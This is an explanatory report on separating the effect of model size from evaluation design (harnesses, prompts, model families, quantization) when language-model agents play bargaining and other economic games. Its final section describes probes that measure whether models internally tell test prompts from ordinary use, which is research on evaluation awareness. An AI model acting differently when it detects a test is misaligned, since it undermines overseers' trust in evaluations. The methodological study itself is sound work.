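# Model size and the behaviour of language-model agents in economic tasks: separating gains due to size from effects of the evaluation

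## What is being compared: model size, economic tasks and the software around a model

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes a reply by picking one token after another, each based on the text so far. Since about 2023, researchers have placed these models in situations that economists first designed to study people, such as bargaining over a price, paying into a common pool, setting prices against a competitor, and running a small firm. These are economic agent tasks, which last several turns and require a model to make choices with payoffs.

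Many of the studies include models of different sizes, so it is easy to plot earnings against size. People usually conclude from such a plot that larger models strike better deals. Whether they are right depends on how else the models differed and on the software through which they played.

### Parameters, families and ladders

A model's size is its parameter count, the number of weights fitted in training. A 4B model has four billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a 32B model needs about eight times the computation of a 4B model for the same text.

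Parameter counts differ in what they include. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. Published totals often include embeddings, which can make up a large share of a very small model's parameters. Mixture-of-experts models have a total count and a smaller active count, because they use only some of their weights on any given token.

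A model family is a set of models from one developer and one generation, released in several sizes with similar training and the same chat format (the markers that separate instructions, user text and reply). A model-size ladder is a series of models of increasing parameter count, all run on the same task, and each model is a rung. Size comparisons are cleanest when all the rungs come from one family. Some developers publish no parameter counts and only rank their models as small, middle or flagship. Each of these ranks is a capability tier, and a higher tier may differ from a lower one in much besides size.

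### One turn of a bargaining game

*GLEE* (2024), a framework of economic games that both people and models can play, includes a price negotiation with very short rules. Alice owns a product worth at least $8,000 to her. She names a price to Bob without knowing what the product is worth to him. Bob can accept or reject the price, and if he rejects it, he may make a counteroffer. Alice can accept the counteroffer or name a new price, and so on. At any point she can stop negotiating and sell to a third person, John, for $8,000.

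A person can play this game from an instruction screen, but a model playing Alice needs a program, called the harness, to turn the state of the game into text and the model's reply into a move. The harness also builds the prompt, offers tools, carries out the model's calls and decides when a run ends. The bargaining benchmark *TERMS-Bench* (2026) documents its harness in enough detail for us to follow Alice's turn through a similar one.

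The turn begins with a message in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields. The message gives the model's role, its reservation price (the worst price it should accept, $8,000 for Alice), the round number, the rounds remaining, whether an offer is pending, the model's last offer, and the decisions allowed at this point. The model must return a single JSON object with a decision (Offer, Accept or Reject), a price if the decision is Offer, and a plain-language message to the other side. For example, it might offer $9,400 and comment on the product's condition.

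The harness now scans the reply for a complete pair of outer braces, reads the fields and checks them. Accepting is legal only when there is an offer to accept. An offer needs a number, and if the number is outside the permitted range, the harness moves it to the nearest bound and records a violation. If the harness can read nothing in the reply, it plays a fallback move, whereas *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tells the buyer in its prompt that a badly formatted reply will result in outright failure. The $9,400 offer passes the checks, so the harness registers it and delivers the message.

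Then the other side answers. In TERMS-Bench, the other side is a fixed simulated policy rather than a second language model, so every model under test faces the same opponent. The opponent's answer goes into the model's next prompt, and the loop repeats until the two sides agree or the rounds run out. If Alice sells at $9,200 to Bob, who would have paid $10,000, the trade creates a total gain of $2,000, of which she gets $1,200. Her surplus share, the fraction of the total gain that one side obtains, is 60 percent.

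Some of that 60 percent may be due to the harness. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the harness assembles each prompt from the full dialogue, the current offer and a block of instructions that changes during the negotiation. From turn 31, the instructions include accepting any offer above the model's reservation value. A deal closed on turn 31 therefore shows that the model can follow an instruction, but not whether it would have accepted the offer without one.

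The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic language model as the sum of a language model and a harness. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic.

Anthropic uses "scaffold" to mean the agent's harness. For comparing model sizes, it is more useful to limit the word to the extra planning steps, prompts or memory added to a harness to improve a model's performance. Adding a scaffold is one form of elicitation, which covers everything an evaluator does to bring out what a trained model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists techniques such as prompts that encourage breaking a task into parts, access to a Python interpreter or the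 internet, and generating several replies and keeping the best.

The institute cites research estimating that elicitation improves performance as much as five to twenty times the training compute would. Compute grows in proportion to parameter count when models are trained on the same amount of text, so this is roughly equivalent to moving from a 4B model to one between 20B and 80B. The estimate does not come from bargaining games, but the effect of a difference in elicitation could plausibly be as large as the effect of size that a ladder of models is meant to measure.

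### Why people expect larger models to do better

The expectation goes back to the scaling laws of 2020. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. With enough training text, loss fell along a smooth curve, L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076, where N is the parameter count without embeddings and Nc is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and an eightfold increase multiplies it by about 0.85. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such curves as local empirical fits, not as a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would lead to better results on language tasks, and their formula does not predict the price at which Alice sells.

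*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models with multiple-choice questions on 49 elements of economic rationality, from arithmetic to ignoring sunk costs to finding the best response in a game. Scores followed parameter count closely. In the Llama 2 family, the 7B model got 9 percent right, the 13B model 16 percent and the 70B model 42 percent. Across all the models tested, those under 40B did not reliably beat random guessing.

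Random guessing would have scored higher than that 9 percent, so ignorance of economics cannot be the whole explanation. These Llama 2 models had not been trained to follow instructions, and part of the shortfall may have come from the way they answered. Raman and colleagues call their scores lower bounds because other prompts might raise them. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the study, to explain its reasoning, its score on one element rose from 0.08 to 0.51 on a scale where zero is equivalent to guessing. The study also tested models only on single questions, with no opponent responding to their answers.

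### Three questions that one chart can seem to answer

A chart might compare the shares of the surplus that a 4B and a 32B model from the same family get when each plays Alice. Readers can take the chart as an answer to any of three questions.

To measure the effect of size under one fixed design, researchers give every model the same prompt, interface and number of rounds. The result holds for that design. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model's results with a prompt that works badly for it are poor evidence of what it could do with a suitable one. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which nine countries and the European Union work on testing methods. A gap between a large and a small model might therefore come from bargaining skill or from a prompt that the small model could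 not use.

**What does size do when evaluators get the best out of every model?** Here, prompts and settings may differ between model sizes, but the scoring should stay the same. NAAIMES recommends comparable scoring in every case. Tuning effort should also be equal. If an evaluator spends a week tuning the 32B model and an afternoon on the 4B model, the results partly reflect the difference in effort. NAAIMES also recommends tuning on different items from those used for the reported result, since the winning prompt may otherwise score well because it happens to suit those items. In a bargaining study, that would mean trying out prompts on one set of products and reservation prices and reporting results on another.

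A buyer of the product as shipped gets the model along with the vendor's harness, default settings and hosting. NAAIMES warns that providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance with a shorter input limit or with weights stored at lower precision. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes procurement decisions among those that evaluation reports inform. A buyer doesn't need to know whether the flagship wins because of its parameters or because of a better prompt, but a researcher studying the effect of size does.

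Invented figures show how much the measured gap between a 4B and a 32B model can depend on the setup. Under one fixed prompt, the 4B model gets 30 percent of the surplus and the 32B model gets 50 percent. After equal and careful tuning, they get 46 and 52 percent. The vendor bundles the small model with a bargaining scaffold and sells the large one without one, and as shipped they get 45 and 42 percent. The larger model is ahead by 20 points, ahead by 6 or behind by 3, depending on the setup, but charts of the three comparisons would have the same axis labels.

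### Higher payoffs and human behaviour

Researchers also have to decide what counts as better performance. One measure is payoff, such as dollars earned, share of the surplus, or a simulated firm's balance at the end of the year. The other is similarity to human participants, which matters to anyone who hopes to use models in place of people in experiments. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, contrast this second aim with translation, mathematics and coding, where there are correct answers.

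A larger model can do better than a smaller one on earnings but worse on similarity to human behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In a single round, the responder earns most by accepting any positive amount, but many people refuse small offers. If the 4B model rejects one dollar out of ten and the 32B model accepts it, the 32B model has earned more and behaved less like a person.

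The same thing can happen with measures of rationality. Wang and colleagues use a task in which a player makes 25 decisions, each time dividing 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. An index from 0 to 1 measures how consistent the choices are with maximising some stable utility. In earlier experiments with people, average scores on the risk version ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. A model whose score rises from 0.93 to 1 has become more consistent, and its score is now above the range of human averages.

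Likeness to humans can also mean several things. Wang and colleagues also run a kind of Turing test, in which they draw one score at random from the model and one from the human participants, then check which is more probable under the human distribution. A model that always returned the most common human score would never lose this comparison, even though human scores vary. STEER lets users grade a model either on its rationality or on how well it reproduces human biases, so the same answers can score well or badly depending on which they choose.

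### Confounds and interactions

Children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Age is a confound here, meaning that it changes along with the supposed cause and could itself explain the difference in outcomes. Comparisons of model size can be confounded in the same way. If a developer gave its 32B model more training in tool use than its 4B model, we cannot attribute the larger model's better bargaining to parameter count alone.

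An interaction is a different problem. Ask a tall person and a short person to fetch a jar from a high shelf. Without a stool, only the tall one reaches it. With a stool, both do. The advantage of height is real, but its amount depends on the stool. In the same way, a size-by-design interaction is a difference in the measured effect of size when the prompt, interface or score changes. Write Y for surplus share and A and B for two designs:

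interaction = [Y(32B, A) − Y(4B, A)] − [Y(32B, B) − Y(4B, B)]

With the invented figures above, and with the fixed prompt as A and the tuned prompts as B, this is (50 − 30) − (52 − 46) = 14 points.

An evaluator can deal with a confound by holding it constant or by choosing models that do not differ in it. Holding the prompt constant does not remove an interaction, because the evaluator then measures only one of the two size effects, 20 points or 6. To detect the interaction, the evaluator has to run the ladder at least twice, with a different design each time.

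## Choosing the models: what else changes with parameter count

The choice of models can introduce confounds into a size comparison before anyone writes a prompt. Some choices rule out most of these confounds, while others rule out almost none.

### Four kinds of ladder

Researchers can best isolate the effect of size by training the models themselves, with one network design and one body of text. They then know everything that went into each model, and they can vary the parameter count and the amount of text separately. Training is expensive, so controlled series rarely go above about 12B parameters, and models trained on such a budget may be too weak to complete a negotiation.

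The next best choice is a single released family, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which are large enough to bargain. Comparing models within the family can show whether the developer's larger models do better than its smaller ones under a given evaluation design. This comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of parameter count, because developers often train their small and large models differently.

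Ladders that mix model families are even weaker. In *OdysSim* (2026), a study of how well language models simulate human behaviour, an 8B Llama model scores 10.04 overall on PL, a measure where lower is better, and a 32B Qwen3 model scores 12.41. A ladder built from these two would suggest that larger models do worse, even though the score improves with size within Qwen3, from 19.88 at 4B to 14.13 at 8B and 12.41 at 32B. (All four are instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions.) Mixed families are still useful for checking whether a trend holds beyond one developer, provided the analyst fits a separate slope for each family.

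Outsiders have to guess the sizes of commercial model tiers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, treats a price about five times higher as some evidence that Anthropic's Mythos model is about five times larger, but price also depends on profit margins and hardware. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. A buyer can still compare tiers to learn whether the flagship earns more than the cheaper model, but the chart should label the models by tier name and leave out estimated parameter counts.

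### Eighty-five models trained on one corpus

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) studied whether scale makes models better at simulating people. They used 85 models with between 0.2B and 12B parameters, which Held and others had trained from scratch. This kind of model series best isolates the effect of scale, because all the models share the Qwen3 architecture and were trained on the same corpus of web text.

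The training budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10^20 operations can train a 1B model on about 17 billion tokens but a 10B model on only 1.7 billion. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore gets less text, and beyond some point it does worse than a smaller one. The researchers found the best combination of model size and amount of text for each budget, then plotted their results against compute. Both size and text increase along that line, so it shows the effect of training compute rather than of parameter count alone.

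The models had to predict three kinds of human response:

- how a demographic group answered questions in the World Values Survey;
- which option a participant in a psychology experiment chose next, using a collection of experiments called Psych-101;
- how members of a long-running American panel answered in 2019, given their earlier answers.

Loss fell steadily as compute increased on all three. A straight-line fit on logarithmic scales explained 97 percent of the variation for the experiments, 88 percent for the panel and 85 percent for the survey.

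These models were too weak to show how much a lower loss improves accuracy. Ziems and colleagues therefore also tested 35 released models from seven families, with 0.5B to 70B parameters, and used them to convert loss into accuracy. In a bandit task, where participants chose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, the best model predicted 72 percent of choices correctly, and the researchers estimate that reaching 90 percent would take about 40 times more compute. On the panel, the best model got 65 percent right, and they estimate that five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times more compute. In the survey, models with better general benchmark scores were clearly better at simulating Canadians, but hardly better at simulating Pakistanis, who appear less often in the training text.

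These forecasts extend the trend well past the largest model in the controlled series. They also rely on the 35 released models to convert loss to accuracy, so that step has all the weaknesses of a mixed-family ladder.

For at least a third of the psychology experiments, including studies of risk aversion, Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to help. They suggest this may be because a person's attitude to risk can change between sessions, so there is less of a stable pattern to predict, or because people and models may use different rules of thumb. The experiment with no improvement at all was a bandit task with correlated rewards, where learning about one option also gives information about others. People and models may work out those correlations differently, in which case a larger model would not necessarily choose more like a person.

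Another possible explanation was that the smaller models could not learn these tasks from examples in a prompt. To check, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 0.5B to 8B, on the experiments themselves. Among five tasks that had scaled badly, larger models then did significantly better on only one, a bandit task linked to how heavily people discount the future. The same training did give larger models a significant advantage on two comparison tasks that had scaled well, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the flat results.

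I take this as good evidence that size did not help on those tasks within that range, but weaker evidence about why.

A flat line could mean either that the models lack a human bias or that the choices are too erratic for anyone to predict better. The study also leaves out negotiation and other multi-turn interactions. Because it measures how closely models resemble people, it does not show whether larger models earn more.

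### What can differ inside a released family

**Training data.** A developer may train its 32B model on more text than its 4B model. If the 4B model is trained on 10 trillion tokens and the 32B model on 20 trillion, the larger model has eight times the parameters but 16 times the training compute. In a chart of results against size, any gain from the extra text will look like an effect of size. If the smaller model were trained on more text instead, the gap in results would shrink. Developers often publish token counts, so an evaluator can choose a family with equal counts or plot the results against training compute as well. Differences in the mix of text are harder to check because developers rarely describe it fully.

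**Distillation** means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Meta made its 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by cutting down the 8B Llama 3.1 model and then training them partly on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. A distilled model may perform better than it would have with ordinary training, which makes size look less important. The training recipe can also change within a model family. Alibaba distilled the chat versions of its dense Qwen3 models up to 14B from larger models, but gave the 32B model its own, longer course of training. A jump in performance between 14B and 32B could therefore come from the change of recipe. Evaluators can check whether the same jump appears in the base models, which have not had chat training, or in a family whose developer used one recipe throughout.

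**Instruction and reasoning training.** The base and instruct versions of a model can give different size trends. In *OdysSim*, where a lower PL score is better, the Qwen3 base models get slightly worse between 4B and 8B, from 12.00 to 12.54, while the instruct models improve from 19.88 to 14.13. Comparing the 4B base model (12.00) with the 32B instruct model (12.41) would suggest that size hardly matters. Evaluators should use the same kind of model at every size and, where the task allows it, also run the base models. Many economic games don't allow it, because a base model may never produce a legal move.

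**Numerical precision.** Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The weights of a 32B model take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. An evaluator with one graphics card may therefore quantize the 32B model and run the 4B model at 16 bits. If quantization hurts performance, it lowers only the large model's score, and the effect of size looks too small. Quantizing only the small model has the opposite effect. The simplest check is to take a model that fits in memory at 16 bits and run it at both precisions on the same games, although the result may not carry over exactly to other sizes.

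**Total and active parameters.** Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 30B parameters, of which it uses about 3B for each token. It needs the memory of a 30B model but roughly the computation of a 3B one. If it earned as much as an ordinary (dense) 14B model, plotting it at 30B would make size look less useful, while plotting it at 3B would make small models look unusually good. Evaluators can leave such models out of comparisons between dense models of different sizes, or plot the results once with each count and check whether the conclusion holds.

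### Small models on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Oh and Gobet (2026) faced several of these problems at once in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned 14 models from four families, ranging from 135M to 14B parameters, on the 10.7 million human choices in Psych-101. Their baseline was their own reproduction of Centaur, a 70B Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data.

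In two of the four families, SmolLM and OLMo, the larger models also belonged to a newer generation and accepted longer inputs. Some experimental sessions are very long, and the input limit cut off 39.6 percent of the trials for the older OLMo model but 2.5 percent for the newer one. Any advantage of the larger OLMo model could therefore come from receiving more of each session. For this reason, Oh and Gobet based their main conclusions on eight Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with equal input limits. The Llama series still includes Meta's two distilled models.

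Each model's score is based on the probability it gave to the choices people actually made. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models scored almost the same, from 0.509 to 0.537 (lower is better), which corresponds to a typical probability of 58 to 60 percent for the person's choice. The 70B baseline scored 0.524, in the middle of the range. Fine-tuning improved a model's score by 0.188 on average, whereas going from the 0.6B to the 14B Qwen3 model improved it by only 0.019.

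On 18 experiments that were not in the training data, the same eight models scored from 0.788 to 1.033, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 45 and 36 percent. The largest model in each family was clearly the best. After fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model ten times larger was 0.014 better on familiar experiments and 0.104 better on unfamiliar ones. The difference of 0.090 is a size-by-design interaction caused by the choice of test tasks.

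How small a model can match the 70B baseline also depends on the fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet used adapters, small sets of added weights that they trained while leaving the original weights unchanged. The smallest model to match the baseline was 8B with the smallest adapters, 3B with adapters of the baseline's capacity, and 0.6B with adapters of four times that capacity. The 0.6B model that matched the baseline therefore differed from it in adapter capacity as well as size. Precision also differed, since the baseline's original weights were stored at 4 bits and those of the smaller models at 16.

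Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models did better on the unfamiliar experiments than the 14B Qwen3 model with no fine-tuning, so the results do not show that a 0.6B model can replace a 70B model in general. Similarly, in economic games, a small model could plausibly keep up with a larger one in a standard ultimatum game that its training text describes many times, but fall behind when the rules are new. An evaluator who tests only well-known games could miss a real advantage of size.

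### Why a newer small model can beat an older large one

Mixing model generations is risky because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this algorithmic progress as better algorithms or data reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

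*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that each year developers need about a sixth of the training compute to reach the same capability. If both were trained on the same amount of text, a new 4B model would match a 24B model from a year earlier. If developers split the saving equally between parameters and text, it would match a model of about 10B. These figures are illustrations, because the estimate comes from general benchmarks and other estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several estimates of around three or four times a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times when it includes the training that follows pretraining. Even at the low end, comparing models released a year or two apart could hide or exaggerate a size effect.

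Some gains in capability do not show up in the loss that the 2020 scaling laws predict. Developers measure this pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for good answers or completed tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that the index scores come from differing evaluation set-ups, so small gaps may mean little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to explain this way. A larger network usually has a lower loss, but a model with more reinforcement learning can still score higher.

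Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A new generation could therefore raise the 32B model's score more than the 4B model's and make the slope steeper, so measuring the generation's benefit once and subtracting it at every model size may not work. It is better to test every model size in each generation and compare the slopes.

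### What to record for every rung

Evaluators should write "not disclosed" where a developer gives no information, so that readers do not assume the models are the same in that respect.

- **Identity:** the exact model name and version, the release date and, for a hosted model, the provider and the dates of the runs.
- **Size:** total and active parameters, and whether the count includes embeddings. For a commercial model of unknown size, record the tier.
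- **Pretraining:** the number of tokens, the date at which the data ends, and any known difference in data from the other rungs.
- **Distillation:** the larger model that served as teacher, and whether the developer cut this model down from a larger one.
- **Later training:** base, instruct or reasoning version, and any stage that only some of the rungs went through.
- **Fine-tuning by the evaluator:** the data, the number of examples and the adapter capacity.
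- **Precision:** bits per weight and the quantization method.
- **Input limit:** the maximum number of tokens, and the share of runs in which the harness had to cut the history.

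## Prompt wording and presentation

A prompt can suit some model sizes better than others, even when every model gets the same wording.

### How a shared prompt can favour one size

Long instructions tend to hurt weaker models more. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three commercial models prompts with between one and twenty instructions, such as a word limit, a required heading or a reply in JSON. All three models followed a single instruction about 96 percent of the time. With twenty instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60 percent of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 percent and GPT-5-mini 20 percent. (Some instructions contradicted each other, so no model could have followed them all.)

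Anand and Chattaraj then had Sonnet rewrite each set of instructions as a checklist, noting which instruction took priority in a conflict. For sets of eight or more, the checklist raised GPT-5-mini's rate by 11 points and Gemini's by 3, and made no reliable difference to Sonnet's. They also compared small, middle and large models from three developers. The small models gained 6 to 9 points and the large ones at most 4, but this came from a single run with twenty instructions. Which model was weakest also depended on the task, since GPT-5-mini nearly matched Sonnet at writing code.

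A bargaining prompt that sets a role, a reservation price, a deadline, a reply format and a tone all at once could make a small model look like a worse bargainer than it is. An extremely long prompt can instead hide differences between models. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five models wrote a reply that followed every rule once the prompt contained 80 rules.

Prompts that don't limit reply length can put larger models at a disadvantage. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, from 0.5B to 405B, on 1,485 benchmark problems. Large models did better on 715 of them and small models on 115. Hakim gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without a limit on reply length (50 words for mathematics, for example). The limit raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2 to 66.5 percent and lowered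 the small models' by 3.1 points, so the small models' lead shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 points.

The limit reversed the ranking on two benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small models led by 13.1 points without the limit, and the large models led by 7.7 points with it. On a set of science questions, the small models led by 27.3 points without the limit, and the large models led by 15.9 points with it. The limit did not help the large models on reading comprehension, where the small models' lead went from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

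The reversals rest on few problems, because only 13 of the 115 came from GSM8K and 11 from the science set. Hakim picked the problems because large models had done badly on them under the standard prompt. Some of those failures were probably due to chance effects of that wording, and almost any new wording would have corrected a few. The experiment did not include a neutral rewording with no length limit, which would have shown how many. The results show that a length limit can change which model size does better on selected problems, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens.

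The way people write prompts can also favour one model size. Evaluators usually try a draft on one model and fix whatever goes wrong, so the finished prompt corrects that model's mistakes but perhaps not those of other models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a test in which prompts tuned for each of 11 models were given to the other ten. On a task about whether one statement follows from another, accuracy fell by 1.4 percent on average. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a prompt trimmed to the minimum for a 32B Qwen2.5 model did not work on any of the other five models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates did not transfer even between models of the same family.

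### Rewording the task or changing it

Some prompt changes affect only how the information is presented, such as turning a paragraph of rules into a list or swapping the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma. Others add content, which models of different sizes may use differently.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count a change to a prompt as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. A bargaining game has no correct answer, so an evaluator should instead check that a rewording leaves the player with the same payoffs, legal moves, number of rounds, information about the other side and strategic advice.

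Checking the payoffs alone is not enough, because prompts with identical payoffs can still give a model different information. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates, from reconstructed results of earlier work, that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more when a prompt describes a game as sharing between friends than when it describes the same game as business. A person might reasonably act on the information that the players are friends.

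The scale of the payoffs in a prompt can also affect behaviour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five commercial models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor should not change the best strategy, but it changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions. By contrast, changing how patient the players are, as some supply-chain bargaining studies do, alters the incentives.

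For Alice, who can always sell her product to John for $8,000, the distinction works out as follows.

| Change to Alice's prompt | What it changes | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as a list instead of a paragraph | Presentation only | Vary it across prompt versions |
| Bob is a friend | Adds a relationship | Test it as a separate condition |
| Messages under 50 words | Adds an instruction | Test it as a separate condition |
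| Advice to open high and concede slowly | Adds a strategy | Count it as elicitation |
| John pays $9,000 | Changes the payoffs | Count it as a different game |

Even changes to presentation alone can alter how models rank. Romanou and colleagues made small changes to the text of standard benchmarks, and a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases. Among the Qwen3 models, the most harmful padding, such as stray quotation marks or line breaks around the question, lowered average scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks by 7 points for the 4B model, 16 for the 8B and 5 for the 32B. A size trend measured on padded prompts could therefore dip at 8B because of the padding rather than the task. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o lowered these three models' scores by only about a point or less.

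Small models are often more sensitive to rewording, but not always. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions for six kinds of task, including coding and mathematics, into short pieces and gave each model all the pieces as a bulleted list in one prompt. The 15 models kept 95 percent of their original scores on average, while three smaller ones (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku) kept 86 to 92 percent. They conclude that harmless rephrasing affects small models more.

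The pattern is inconsistent, though. Llama 3.3 70B kept 93 percent, only slightly more than the 8B model's 92, and the small model Phi-4 kept 99. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of the Llama 2 chat models in which the spread of scores across prompts rose slightly between 7B and 70B. For the 70B model, the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a large model will do equally well with any reasonable prompt.

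### One decision per turn or all at once

In an economic experiment with several decisions, the evaluator must also choose whether to ask for them one at a time, with the earlier exchanges still in view, or all in one prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both formats on the risk version of the 25 budget decisions described earlier and on a social version, in which the model divides the points between itself and another player. The table gives the average consistency index, where 1 is perfect consistency.

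| Model | Risk: one per turn | Risk: all in one prompt | Social: one per turn | Social: all in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.994 | 0.889 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Putting everything in one prompt made Llama and Qwen much less consistent and left GPT-4o and DeepSeek almost unchanged. On the risk task, GPT-4o's lead over Qwen grew from 0.02 to 0.26. With the same budgets, Qwen's score fell from the top of the range of human averages to well below it, so whether Qwen appears as consistent as people depends on how the prompt is presented.

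Wang and colleagues suggest that a single reply leaves less room for step-by-step reasoning. This would make the single prompt harder for a small model, even though it contains the same 25 budgets. However, the four models come from four developers, so the difference may not be due to size. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also score so close to the maximum that the index might not show a small loss of ability. Running several Qwen2.5 models of different sizes in both formats would be a better test.

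More turns do not always help small models. When Laban and colleagues revealed each instruction in pieces over several turns instead of all at once, performance fell by 39 percent on average. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5 percent of its original score and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5 percent, so their proportional losses were about the same. The models often committed to an answer before they had all the information, and then relied too heavily on that answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each turn contained a complete decision.

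Even when two models lose the same proportion of their scores, the gap between them in points shrinks. If a large model scores 90 and a small one 45, and each loses 40 percent of its score, the large model's lead falls from 45 points to 27.

### A size trend whose direction followed the prompt

The most thorough demonstration that a prompt can determine whether a measure rises or falls with model size is from outside economics. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a method for measuring whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference between the two averages is a direction called a probe. They then score how well the probe separates other test prompts from real requests,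 where 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect.

Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, then paired each announcement with each description around identical task text, making 36 pairs. Noël used each pair to build a probe for four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 7B parameters. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the pairs. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

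Noël reversed the trend by changing only the description of ordinary use and keeping the announcement of a monitored trial the same. The correlation was +0.94 when ordinary use was described as the model working as an agent partway through a job, −0.02 when it was described as serving requests from an app, and −0.82 when it was described as a private chat.

Two earlier studies disagreed about this trend. One found that scores rose with size across 15 models (correlation 0.60), and the other found a negative relationship across 11. Both correlations fall within Noël's range, so changing the pair of prompts is enough to reproduce either sign with the same four models. Noël attributes the disagreement to the prompts. The prompts could have caused it, but the two studies also used different models.

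A correlation across four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the scoring prompts into two halves and measured each prompt pair's size trend on both. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so they mostly reflected the prompt pair rather than noise. Trends were also positive for some pairs and negative for others with six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, although most were positive (two thirds for Qwen3 and 83 percent for OLMo-2).

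Differences between models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores, 3.2 percent for Qwen3 and 13.1 percent for OLMo-2. In all three families, a larger share came from the interaction between model and prompt, meaning that the ranking of the models changed with the prompt. Published methods often leave out details such as the handling of line breaks. When Noël included 12 plausible implementations of these details in the Qwen2.5 analysis, they accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance.

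The following formula estimates how reliably a design can rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × prompt)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

For Qwen2.5, reliability was 0.018 with one prompt and one set of test items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because adding items does not reduce the variance from the interaction between model and prompt. Unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

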